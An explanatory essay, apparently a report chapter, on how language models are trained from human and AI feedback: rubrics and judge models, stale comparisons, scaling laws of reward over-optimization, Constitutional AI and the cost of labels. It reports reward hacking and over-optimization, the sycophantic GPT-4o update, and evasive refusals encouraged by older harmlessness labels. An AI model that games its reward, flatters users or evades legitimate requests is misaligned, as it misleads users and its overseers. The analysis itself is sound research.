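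The human contribution to the 0.80 is the criteria and weights, which the pharmacist supplied. A judge model gave the verdicts, and the rest is arithmetic. The pharmacist never sees whether the model applied the criteria as intended.

The judge's instructions also matter. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses the same elements: a criterion, its positive or negative points, and a record of whether an answer met it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Its grading prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, covers one criterion at a time. The prompt has to explain that "met" counts against an answer when the criterion carries negative points, and that an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion with several parts.

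AI judges differ considerably even with identical instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on medical answers with the majority verdict of three stronger models on the same answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 83%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most research still relies on a single judge and treats the choice as a technical detail. The paper instead uses several judges together to produce the training score.

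Often no expert wrote the rubric either. Because human-written rubrics were scarce in medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write them from reference answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria and a further step merges them. A program checks the criteria that have a definite answer, such as a date, and a judge model handles the rest. In both cases, the only human contribution to the score is the reference answer, if a person wrote it.

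Training then proceeds much as it does with a reward model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' method, the assistant writes several answers to the same prompt, and the software reinforces those that score above the group's average. The 0.33 that a blank answer gets automatically therefore gives it no advantage when the other answers also avoid the false claim.

### Why comparisons go stale

A reward model learns from the answers that were available when annotators made their comparisons. Suppose an early assistant gave curt answers and annotators consistently preferred the longer of two. A later version writes at length, so the developer needs to know when an answer is padded, but the old comparisons contain few padded answers.

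Developers therefore prefer on-policy comparisons, which compare answers from the model they are training. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly refers to output from the latest version of a model. Lambert describes a looser usage for preference data, in which answers from the current family of models also count. Demonstrations don't have this problem, since they are meant to show the model something it doesn't yet do.

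Reward models can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those they have seen, so Meta kept collecting new human comparisons as it trained Llama 2. Annotators compared answers from two variants of the model, and new batches of comparisons arrived every week. The team used them to train a better reward model, used that to train a better assistant, and then collected comparisons of the new assistant's answers. It gathered about 1.4 million comparisons and produced five successive versions of the assistant. OpenAI had described the same cycle for InstructGPT, although most of its comparisons came from models trained only to imitate demonstrations.

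Old data still has some value. For the early versions of its assistant, Meta generated many answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions helped considerably. Meta also kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its reward-model data and saw no harm from them.

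Lambert considers on-policy data important but concedes that the need for it is "not well documented". This uncertainty makes it hard to judge how useful public datasets are. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, came from 17 models, so they are all off-policy for a developer training any other model.

Because comparisons go stale, developers have to time their purchases. A typical contract with a data vendor, as Lambert describes it, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a small one costs around $500,000. The developer spends most of the first weeks on calibration, reading the early batches, correcting the instructions and throwing out much of the data. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

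Developers may have to book annotators in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and can't always postpone if the model isn't ready. An inexperienced team can still be paying people in the last weeks to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

Users offer a steadier supply of judgements. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and the answers can come from a version OpenAI is still developing. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests drawing the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often than people who click at random, so the developer can estimate whose choices to keep.

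### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is good at finding where it is wrong. Lambert's *Over Optimization* defines over-optimization as what happens when the training score keeps going up while real performance eventually goes down. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

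On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT endorse almost anything users told it. The company withdrew the update on 28 April. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics. Expert testers reported that the model "felt off", but none of the evaluations before release tracked sycophancy.

Properly measuring the effect of optimising against a reward model would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which the team used to train smaller proxy reward models. The team then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

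The fall followed simple curves. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, so that d measures how far the answers have drifted. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method and for reinforcement learning, the gains in gold score were:

best-of-n: d × (α − β′ × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β′ × log d)

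The constants α and β′ depend on the method and the proxy, and β′ is unrelated to the strictness of the drift penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α / (2β′) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The team chose this form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is luck, because picking the top-scoring answer favours answers that the proxy happened to overrate. Luck alone would make the gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions it wouldn't make quality fall. The second cause, which probably explains the fall, is that some answers are unlike any in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

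Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The drift penalty acted like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score for the same amount of drift. The team warned that this result might depend on the settings it used.

Fresh feedback looked more promising. If a developer splits the same total drift into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β′ × d × log k. This gain was calculated, not tested, and the calculation assumes the constants stay the same in every round. The prediction fits Meta's experience with weekly batches.

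DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it over-optimizes too, along a curve of the same form. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows mathematically how the drift penalty can fail if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. An assistant can then raise its average score without limit by very occasionally giving wildly overrated answers, while its average drift stays small and its true quality doesn't improve.

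Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a drift budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Drifting much further than log M therefore risks over-optimization, while drifting less wastes some of the data. The law also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

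They tested the law with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It fitted far better than a straight line, and the pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted almost as well. As in the 2022 study, a model supplied the labels instead of human annotators, so neither result accounts for the difference between what annotators choose and what people actually want.

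The same problem occurs when answers are graded against a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had three stronger models check the verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply while the score from the three checking models levelled off. On the medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Typically the judge had given credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that only implied a required point. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

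A good judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a similar imbalance, at 76% and 23%. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline, and they ran each experiment only once, with models as the final judges. Still, the ibuprofen rubric above has the same weakness, since three of its four criteria reward adding something, and an answer could surround the important warning with twenty irrelevant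 ones without losing a point.

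## Is human feedback the main signal that models do not supply themselves?

Many people who work with training data believe that models can't get far without human judgement. Foody (2026), of Mercor, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it". The company's undated guide, *When Humans Are Needed*, argues that synthetic data alone can't take a model past the current frontier, because the errors and quirks of the model that wrote the data carry over to the model trained on it. The guide acknowledges that developers who only want to catch up with the leaders may not need people.

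Foody runs Mercor, which sells human expertise to AI developers, so both sources have an interest in the answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doesn't sell training data, holds a similar view in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Patel thinks models have improved mainly because developers keep adding more and better data, with at least hundreds of experts behind each skill. But those experts write example answers, rubrics and practice tasks, so Patel's argument supports the importance of human data in general more than that of human feedback.

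The case for human feedback rests on four claims: that a model can't learn anything new from its own output, that only people know what people want, that human errors do less harm than model errors, and that developers wouldn't pay so much for something they could generate.

### Learning from your own output

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe. This limits what a developer can achieve by repeatedly training a model on answers it writes. For example, software can sharpen a blurred photo of a number plate, but if two plates would have produced the same blur, no software can work out from the photo which one was there.

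Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to training. Let X be what the model should learn, such as which answers are correct. Let Z₁ be the model now, D the data it writes, and Z₂ the model after training on D. Each depends on X only through the one before it:

X → Z₁ → D → Z₂

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. The theorem then gives:

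I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁)

Random sampling makes the answers more varied but doesn't help by itself, because the random numbers have no connection to X. In practice the information usually shrinks, which is one cause of the model collapse covered in a later section. Li and colleagues saw a small case of this when they trained a judge model repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, with no outside criteria, and had it assess the same set of answers each time. It accepted fewer in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although each critique looked reasonable.

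An outside signal S changes the limit:

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁)

The last term is what S reveals about X to someone who already has the model. S could be a proof checker, a search tool, a thermometer, or a person who picks the best of ten answers without writing anything. The argument therefore shows that a model needs some outside signal to gain information, but not that the signal must be human.

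The theorem also proves less about ability than it seems to. The rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, so a program that has the rules already has all the information, in the theorem's sense. DeepMind's AlphaZero still improved from random moves to superhuman play by playing against itself. Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to use information, and much of training is that computation.

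Language models may have unused knowledge of this kind too. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a way to extract it without reference answers. The model writes a solution, then tries to infer the question from the solution, looks for factual and logical errors, and checks that the solution is complete. A solution enters the training data only if it passes every check, each repeated several times. This method can work where a model is better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a recent court ruling.

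Li and colleagues also count a judge model as an outside signal, provided that the developer keeps it fixed. If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, however, I(X; S | Z₁) is zero. Such a judge can keep standards from drifting, but the loop can never contain more information than it began with. A judge that learned from different data can add some information, within limits. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines this in linear regression, a far simpler setting than a language model. Filtering the synthetic data through a verifier improved the estimates at first, but in the long run they converged on what the verifier treated as correct, including its mistakes.

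### Reporting what people want

Whether a joke is funny depends on how people react to it, and a model can't deduce that from axioms. Information about human preferences has to come from humans at some point. Automatic checks weaken this part of the case for human feedback the least.

Human feedback can come from sources other than annotators. People have recorded what they like for centuries, in reviews, complaints and letters of thanks, and pretraining data includes a great deal of this. A pretrained model can already predict that most people prefer a polite refusal to a rude one. It is less likely to predict correctly what a particular user wants today, or how the developer would settle a question on which people disagree, such as how blunt to be about a bad business plan.

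Annotators are also not always the best people to ask. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of human feedback, "prejudgement" and feedback on consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is prejudging, because the approval doesn't depend on how the cake turns out. Someone who bakes the cake and finds it dry is reporting a consequence.

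Many consequences of a model's actions can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. Silver and Sutton suggest that a fitness assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor from exam results. Someone still has to choose the right measures for each user. Silver and Sutton propose a separate neural network that selects and combines measures to suit the user's goal, and is gradually adjusted based on the user's satisfaction. People would then guide the system's goals without grading each action.

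Their list of possible measures also includes profit and likes, which an assistant can increase by flattering people. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a warning that a signal from real users can still reward behavior that is bad for them. Satisfaction scores have the same problem, so the proposed correction might not catch it.

### Noisy people and biased models

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about replacing annotators with models. Under this rule, human preference data is "high-noise, low-bias" and synthetic preference data is "low-noise, high-bias". Lambert calls the rule colloquial and offers no measurements for it.

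The distinction matters because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer 75% of the time. A majority vote of three is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of five about 90%. But if a judge model always prefers the longer answer, it will be wrong whenever the longer answer is worse, however many times it is asked. Training on many examples has much the same averaging effect as voting, even if each example has a single label.

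Li and colleagues found both kinds of error in model judges. They had a judge score 1,000 answers against rubrics, 16 times each. Only 24% of the answers got the same verdict on every criterion all 16 times. A model trained with this judge still learned to follow instructions well, including on unfamiliar tasks, apparently because the disagreements cancelled out. This fits the claim that noise is harmless, but not the half of the rule that says synthetic labels have little noise.

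In another project, the team trained a judge on correct solutions from Google's Gemini, which tends to write at length, and incorrect ones from Xiaomi's terser MiMo. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Once the team mixed the sources, accuracy started improving again.

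The bias there came from how people assembled the data, and annotators have biases of their own. If most of them are impressed by a confident tone, their errors aren't independent, and a larger panel will reward confidence more reliably. The rule holds only to the extent that annotators make different mistakes. Later sections cover how often annotators agree and how human labels compare with AI labels in experiments.

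### What developers pay for

Developers could generate judgements for almost nothing, yet they keep buying them from people. The data supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information on a financial document. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and about two thirds of the total revenue went to contractors. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

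These buyers have some idea of what they are getting, so their purchases are better evidence of the data's value than a vendor's blog. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, describes developers calculating the return on their purchases, training with and without a given dataset to see what it adds, and blacklisting vendors whose data is a mess.

Developers are also secretive about the data. Lambert writes that leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive moat, although academic work finds that synthetic preferences perform comparably. After hackers breached Mercor in 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. But The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) identifies the labs' training methods, along with personal data, as the most sensitive material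 at risk. Companies may be guarding what they ask annotators to do more than the answers they get. Lambert similarly suspects that the advantage may lie partly in users' real prompts and the feedback implicit in their behaviour.

High prices don't show that human feedback is the main signal, either. A price reflects what a little more of something is worth, and web text is cheap partly because there is so much of it. Many of the purchases also aren't feedback. The Chinese report gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of how someone used an app and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a work task, but the people in these records aren't judging a model.

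### The size of a judgement

Whether human feedback is the "main" outside signal depends on the measure. By volume, it isn't even close.

A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, the amount of information in a fair coin flip. It carries less if the annotator is sometimes wrong. If both answers are equally likely to be better beforehand, and the annotator picks the better one with probability p, then the choice carries:

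bits = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

With p at 0.75, the two negative terms are about −0.31 and −0.50, which leaves 0.19 bits per comparison. At 50% accuracy, the annotator is guessing and the result is zero. A million comparisons at 75% accuracy therefore carry about 189,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short text document. At Lambert's range of $1 to $10 per comparison, they would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

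Choosing the best of four answers provides at most 2 bits of information (log₂ 4). Ranking nine answers, as some of OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, yields 36 pairwise comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

For pretraining text, Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives an upper limit of about 16 bits per token, or about 11 after accounting for some tokens being more common than others. The table uses 11. It also includes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from automatic rewards on 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives that count.

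| Signal | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A million comparisons, 75% accurate | 1 million × 0.19 bits | 24 kilobytes |
| A million comparisons without errors | 1 million × 1 bit | 125 kilobytes |
| A million choices of the best of four | 1 million × 2 bits | 250 kilobytes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards | 5.3 million × 1 bit | 660 kilobytes |
| Pretraining text | 10 trillion tokens × 11 bits | 14 terabytes |

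The pretraining text comes out nearly 600 million times as large as the noisy comparisons. The true ratio is smaller because context makes most words easy to guess, but even at 1 bit per token it would be about 50 million. Since people wrote much of that text, human data as a whole may well be the main signal by volume, but human feedback is a negligible part of it.

### Why a few kilobytes can be enough

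Pretraining gives a model many behaviours, and human feedback only has to indicate which ones people want. Similarly, twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one item from a list of about a million, provided that the list already exists. Describing from scratch how to write a polite, accurate paragraph in French would take an enormous amount of data, but selecting that behaviour from those a model already has takes very little.

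In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and let reinforcement learning adjust 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

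The 76% starting score may make the gain look too large. The paper also reproduces an earlier team's figure of 88% for the same untrained model, so part of the improvement could come from learning the expected answer format. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six tests from 40% to 50%, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make it unusually easy to steer.

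Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, about as much information as 1,100 of the noisy comparisons carry. Real training is too inefficient to work with so few comparisons, but the amount of information is clearly not the obstacle.

This is partly because a demonstration carries many bits about things that don't matter. If a thousand answers to a question would be equally good, a model that imitates one of them has to absorb about 10 bits to learn which one the annotator wrote. A reward for any correct answer doesn't include those 10 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* adds that, over many attempts, whatever consistently earns reward builds up while incidental differences cancel. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information small add-on sets of parameters stored. At equal accuracy, imitation stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, while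 reinforcement learning stored about 57.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which labels itself speculative, puts the same idea in terms of signal and noise. Pretraining provides far more bits than reinforcement learning, but few of them concern the task at hand, while nearly all the bits in a good reward do. Reinforcement learning therefore can't teach what takes many bits to learn, such as a language. It also can't teach a model that never succeeds, because every attempt gets the same reward of zero.

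*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning alters a model's choices at relatively few tokens. Similarly, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a very simple change to the parameters recovers most of the effect of this training, apparently by activating lines of reasoning the model already had.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with automatic rewards, mostly mathematics. Human preferences are noisier and involve more than right or wrong, so they probably take more bits to convey. InstructGPT suggests that the number of bits is still manageable, since people preferred a model trained on a modest set of human judgements to one over a hundred times its size. There is a strong case that both human feedback and automatic rewards are important when measured by effect per bit.

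### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton think that human data, including feedback, is becoming a smaller part of what AI systems learn from. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that human data doesn't contain discoveries people have yet to make. In the coming "era of experience", systems would learn mainly by acting and observing the results.

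"Welcome to the Era of Experience" mainly objects that human feedback imposes a ceiling. If a rater judges a plan before anyone tries it, a system can't learn a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. The paper gives the example of a model trained on the expert opinion of earlier centuries, which would have explained physics by spirits 5,000 years ago and by Newton's laws 300 years ago. Experiments corrected those explanations, and more feedback from the experts of the day would not have.

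AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is their example of the alternative. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to test its attempts. People wrote about one in a thousand of its proofs.

Two results from 2026 make the argument much stronger. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts describes it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026). No annotator could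 have demonstrated either answer, because nobody knew it. In mathematics, it is now hard to defend the claim in Mercor's guide that pushing the frontier takes data from people on topics not covered before.

We can't tell from these proofs how much human feedback went into the models behind them. The proofs also aren't a fair sample of what people want from AI. In mathematics the axioms determine what is true, so computation can achieve a great deal without new information, as it did in Go. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. The proof checker Lean verified the Hirsch disproof, but nine mathematicians verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, so even in mathematics the outside signal sometimes came from people.

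Li and colleagues expect progress to be fastest where reliable checks exist, and they identify the capacity to verify answers as the bottleneck elsewhere. By this reasoning, human feedback is the main outside signal for tasks like writing a eulogy or giving career advice. It is a minor signal for formal proofs and one of several for most office work, where only some parts have a right answer.

### Who writes the checks

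Automatic checks also depend on human decisions. Someone decided what Lean should accept as a proof, which problems AlphaProof should practise on, and what a program must do to pass its tests. When a model attempts a task a million times against a test, it may receive a million bits of reward. But if a two-kilobyte test determines all of those rewards, they give the model practice without conveying more than two kilobytes about what the test's author wanted.

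Developers increasingly pay people to build tasks, environments and verifiers rather than to label data, according to the Chinese industry report. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor has followed this demand by buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments. In a reply to Silver and Sutton, the vendor Scale AI accepts that a shift towards experience is under way and presents it as a reason to build new infrastructure. Vendors have a commercial interest in this view, but their customers' orders seem to support it.

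凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains why the orders changed. A computer can test whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write one. The article follows a worker it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing job to AI. On her first project for Mercor, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Katya never judged a model's output on that project, so by a strict definition she gave no feedback.

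Models can also write tests and rubrics, which makes these cheaper to produce but brings the closed-loop problem into the evaluation itself. If the model that writes a test misunderstands the task in the same way as the model being tested, a wrong answer will pass. Running the code still catches crashes, but it can't reveal that both models misunderstood the task.

Human authors make such mistakes too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that software developers had screened for fairness, was once the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026. In an audit of 138 of the tasks, 59.4% had substantial faults, according to the Chinese report. A model rewarded by tests like these would learn to reproduce their authors' oversights and get better at it with practice.

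## Where can AI feedback replace human feedback?

Besides writing tests and rubrics, a model can do an annotator's job of choosing between answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot drafts two replies. The developer shows a judge model the request, both replies and a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful reply", and asks for a 1 or a 2. The developer can then use the judge's next-token probabilities for "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to 100%, as the label. A label of 80% and 20% records a fairly confident preference for the first reply.

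A reward model learns from this label much as it would from a person's choice, except that the loss now has two parts, weighted by the judge's confidence:

loss = −0.8 × log P(first beats second) − 0.2 × log P(second beats first)

The loss is lowest when the reward model also gives the first reply an 80% chance of winning, at a score gap of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If a person had simply picked the first reply, training would keep pushing the two scores further apart. The assistant then trains against the reward model as usual, although no person has compared any replies.

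An AI judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the replies. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. Averaging the two verdicts cancels this bias, but if the judge chose by position alone, the resulting label is close to 50–50 and gives the reward model almost no information.

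### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced a method for training a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They started with an assistant already trained to be helpful using human feedback, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The assistant criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it, repeating this process four times. They then trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewrites.

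In the next stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers and a judge model compared them. The team had written 16 principles for the judge and drew one at random for each pair. Under one principle, the judge chose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The team mixed these with 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, all made by people, so AI feedback supplied about 57% of the total.

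Crowd workers then chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each step. They found the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm, but the comparison wasn't quite fair because the instructions had changed. The workers who made the older labels had chosen the more harmless reply, which favoured evasions like "I can't answer that". For the final tests, the team told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasion. The team acknowledges that this probably lowered the older model's scores.

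The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model recognises harm better than people with the same instructions, but it does show a practical advantage of AI feedback. A developer that changes its mind about evasive answers can rewrite a principle and have a model relabel everything much faster than it could collect new human labels.

Too much training on the judge's labels also made the assistant add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. When the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and training on them made the assistant's answers more extreme. Limiting every probability to between 40% and 60% gave better results. With this limit, the target gap between the two answers' scores was only about 0.41 even when the judge was certain.

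### The same tasks with both kinds of label

Bai and colleagues didn't test human and AI labels under equal conditions, but Lee and colleagues came much closer. They trained small PaLM 2 assistants on preference labels from either people or the largest PaLM 2 model, then had people judge the results.

| What people judged | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
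| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people were about equally likely to prefer either assistant when they compared the two directly. Both assistants wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which accounted for part of their success. Correcting for length lowered their win rates for summaries to 61% and 59%.

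These verdicts are better evidence than agreement with old labels, because people judged what the assistants wrote. But the tasks were short and fairly easy. A rater can read a Reddit post and two summaries in a minute, while checking a legal memo takes much longer. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts for sensitive fields such as medicine and law. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites the study as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback in summarisation and dialogue.

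The paper's largest judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on an estimated 73–77%. However, the team tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which were probably easier. Agreement was also a poor predictor of how much people liked the finished assistant. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices between summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74% against 79%), yet people liked the resulting assistants equally.

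In one experiment, the same model served as both the judge and the starting assistant. It scored its own replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and honesty, with no separate reward model, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. This fits the earlier point that a closed loop can bring out abilities a model already has without adding information. Direct scoring also avoids stale comparisons, because the judge scores the assistant's new replies as training continues.

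### What a label costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a human annotation service. The gap has widened since. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a model costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $100,000 to $1 million from people and under $1,000 from a model. Both would cost more if the judge had to read hours of an agent's work.

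Collecting more labels from a biased AI judge doesn't remove its bias. *ABC-Align* (2026) concludes that removing it requires an outside reference, such as human labels.

Suppose an AI judge prefers a new assistant to the old one in 68% of 100,000 comparisons. People label a random 1,000 of these and prefer the new assistant in 62% of them, while the judge prefers it in 71%. The judge overrates the new assistant by 9 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 68 − 9, or 59%. This can be better than using the 62% alone, because the judge's higher rate on the sample than overall (71% against 68%) suggests that the sample happened to favour the new assistant.

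How much human work this saves depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, written ρ. With unlimited AI labels and the best possible weighting, the number of human labels needed for the same precision falls to:

share still needed = 1 − ρ²

If each assistant wins about half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions, 78% agreement gives a ρ of 0.56, and the developer still needs 69% of the human labels. At 93% agreement, it needs only 26%. *ABC-Align* also cites a 2025 proof that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the labels. This seriously limits a developer whose newest model is better than any available judge.

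Lee and colleagues pooled human and AI labels for summaries and saw no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from correcting for the AI judge's bias during preference training than from simply pooling the labels.

### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can also divide the comparisons between people and models. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues study how to learn which comparisons to send to each. According to Lambert, this and similar research find that results across a broad set of tests are best when people label a set of challenging comparisons and a model labels most of the rest. If people label 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons at $5 each and a model labels the rest at one cent each, the total cost is about $51,000, compared with $500,000 if people label them all.

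Finding the right 10,000 is difficult. A judge's low confidence is an obvious signal, but a judge biased toward long answers may be confident in the very cases it gets wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) has a model label everything, trains a reward model on the labels, and uses the reward model's scores to find the labels most likely to be wrong. People correct those labels, and the cycle repeats.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also used human labels to guide the models. Annotators first checked a small set of comparisons. The team then tested a reward model on this set and searched for new comparisons similar to those it got wrong. Judge models labelled the new comparisons, using up to eight similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The team repeated this eight times, producing roughly a million comparisons, and then used models to sort tens of millions more without human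 help.

To test the labels, the team had different combinations of people and models label the human-checked comparisons again:

| Who labelled | Agreement, objective questions | Agreement, subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

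The last combination did better than people alone, but the reference labels came from people who had used search engines and language models, which put people who weren't allowed those tools at a disadvantage. The judge models in the last row also saw examples from the same reference labels, which could have taught them the labels' conventions as well as what makes an answer good.

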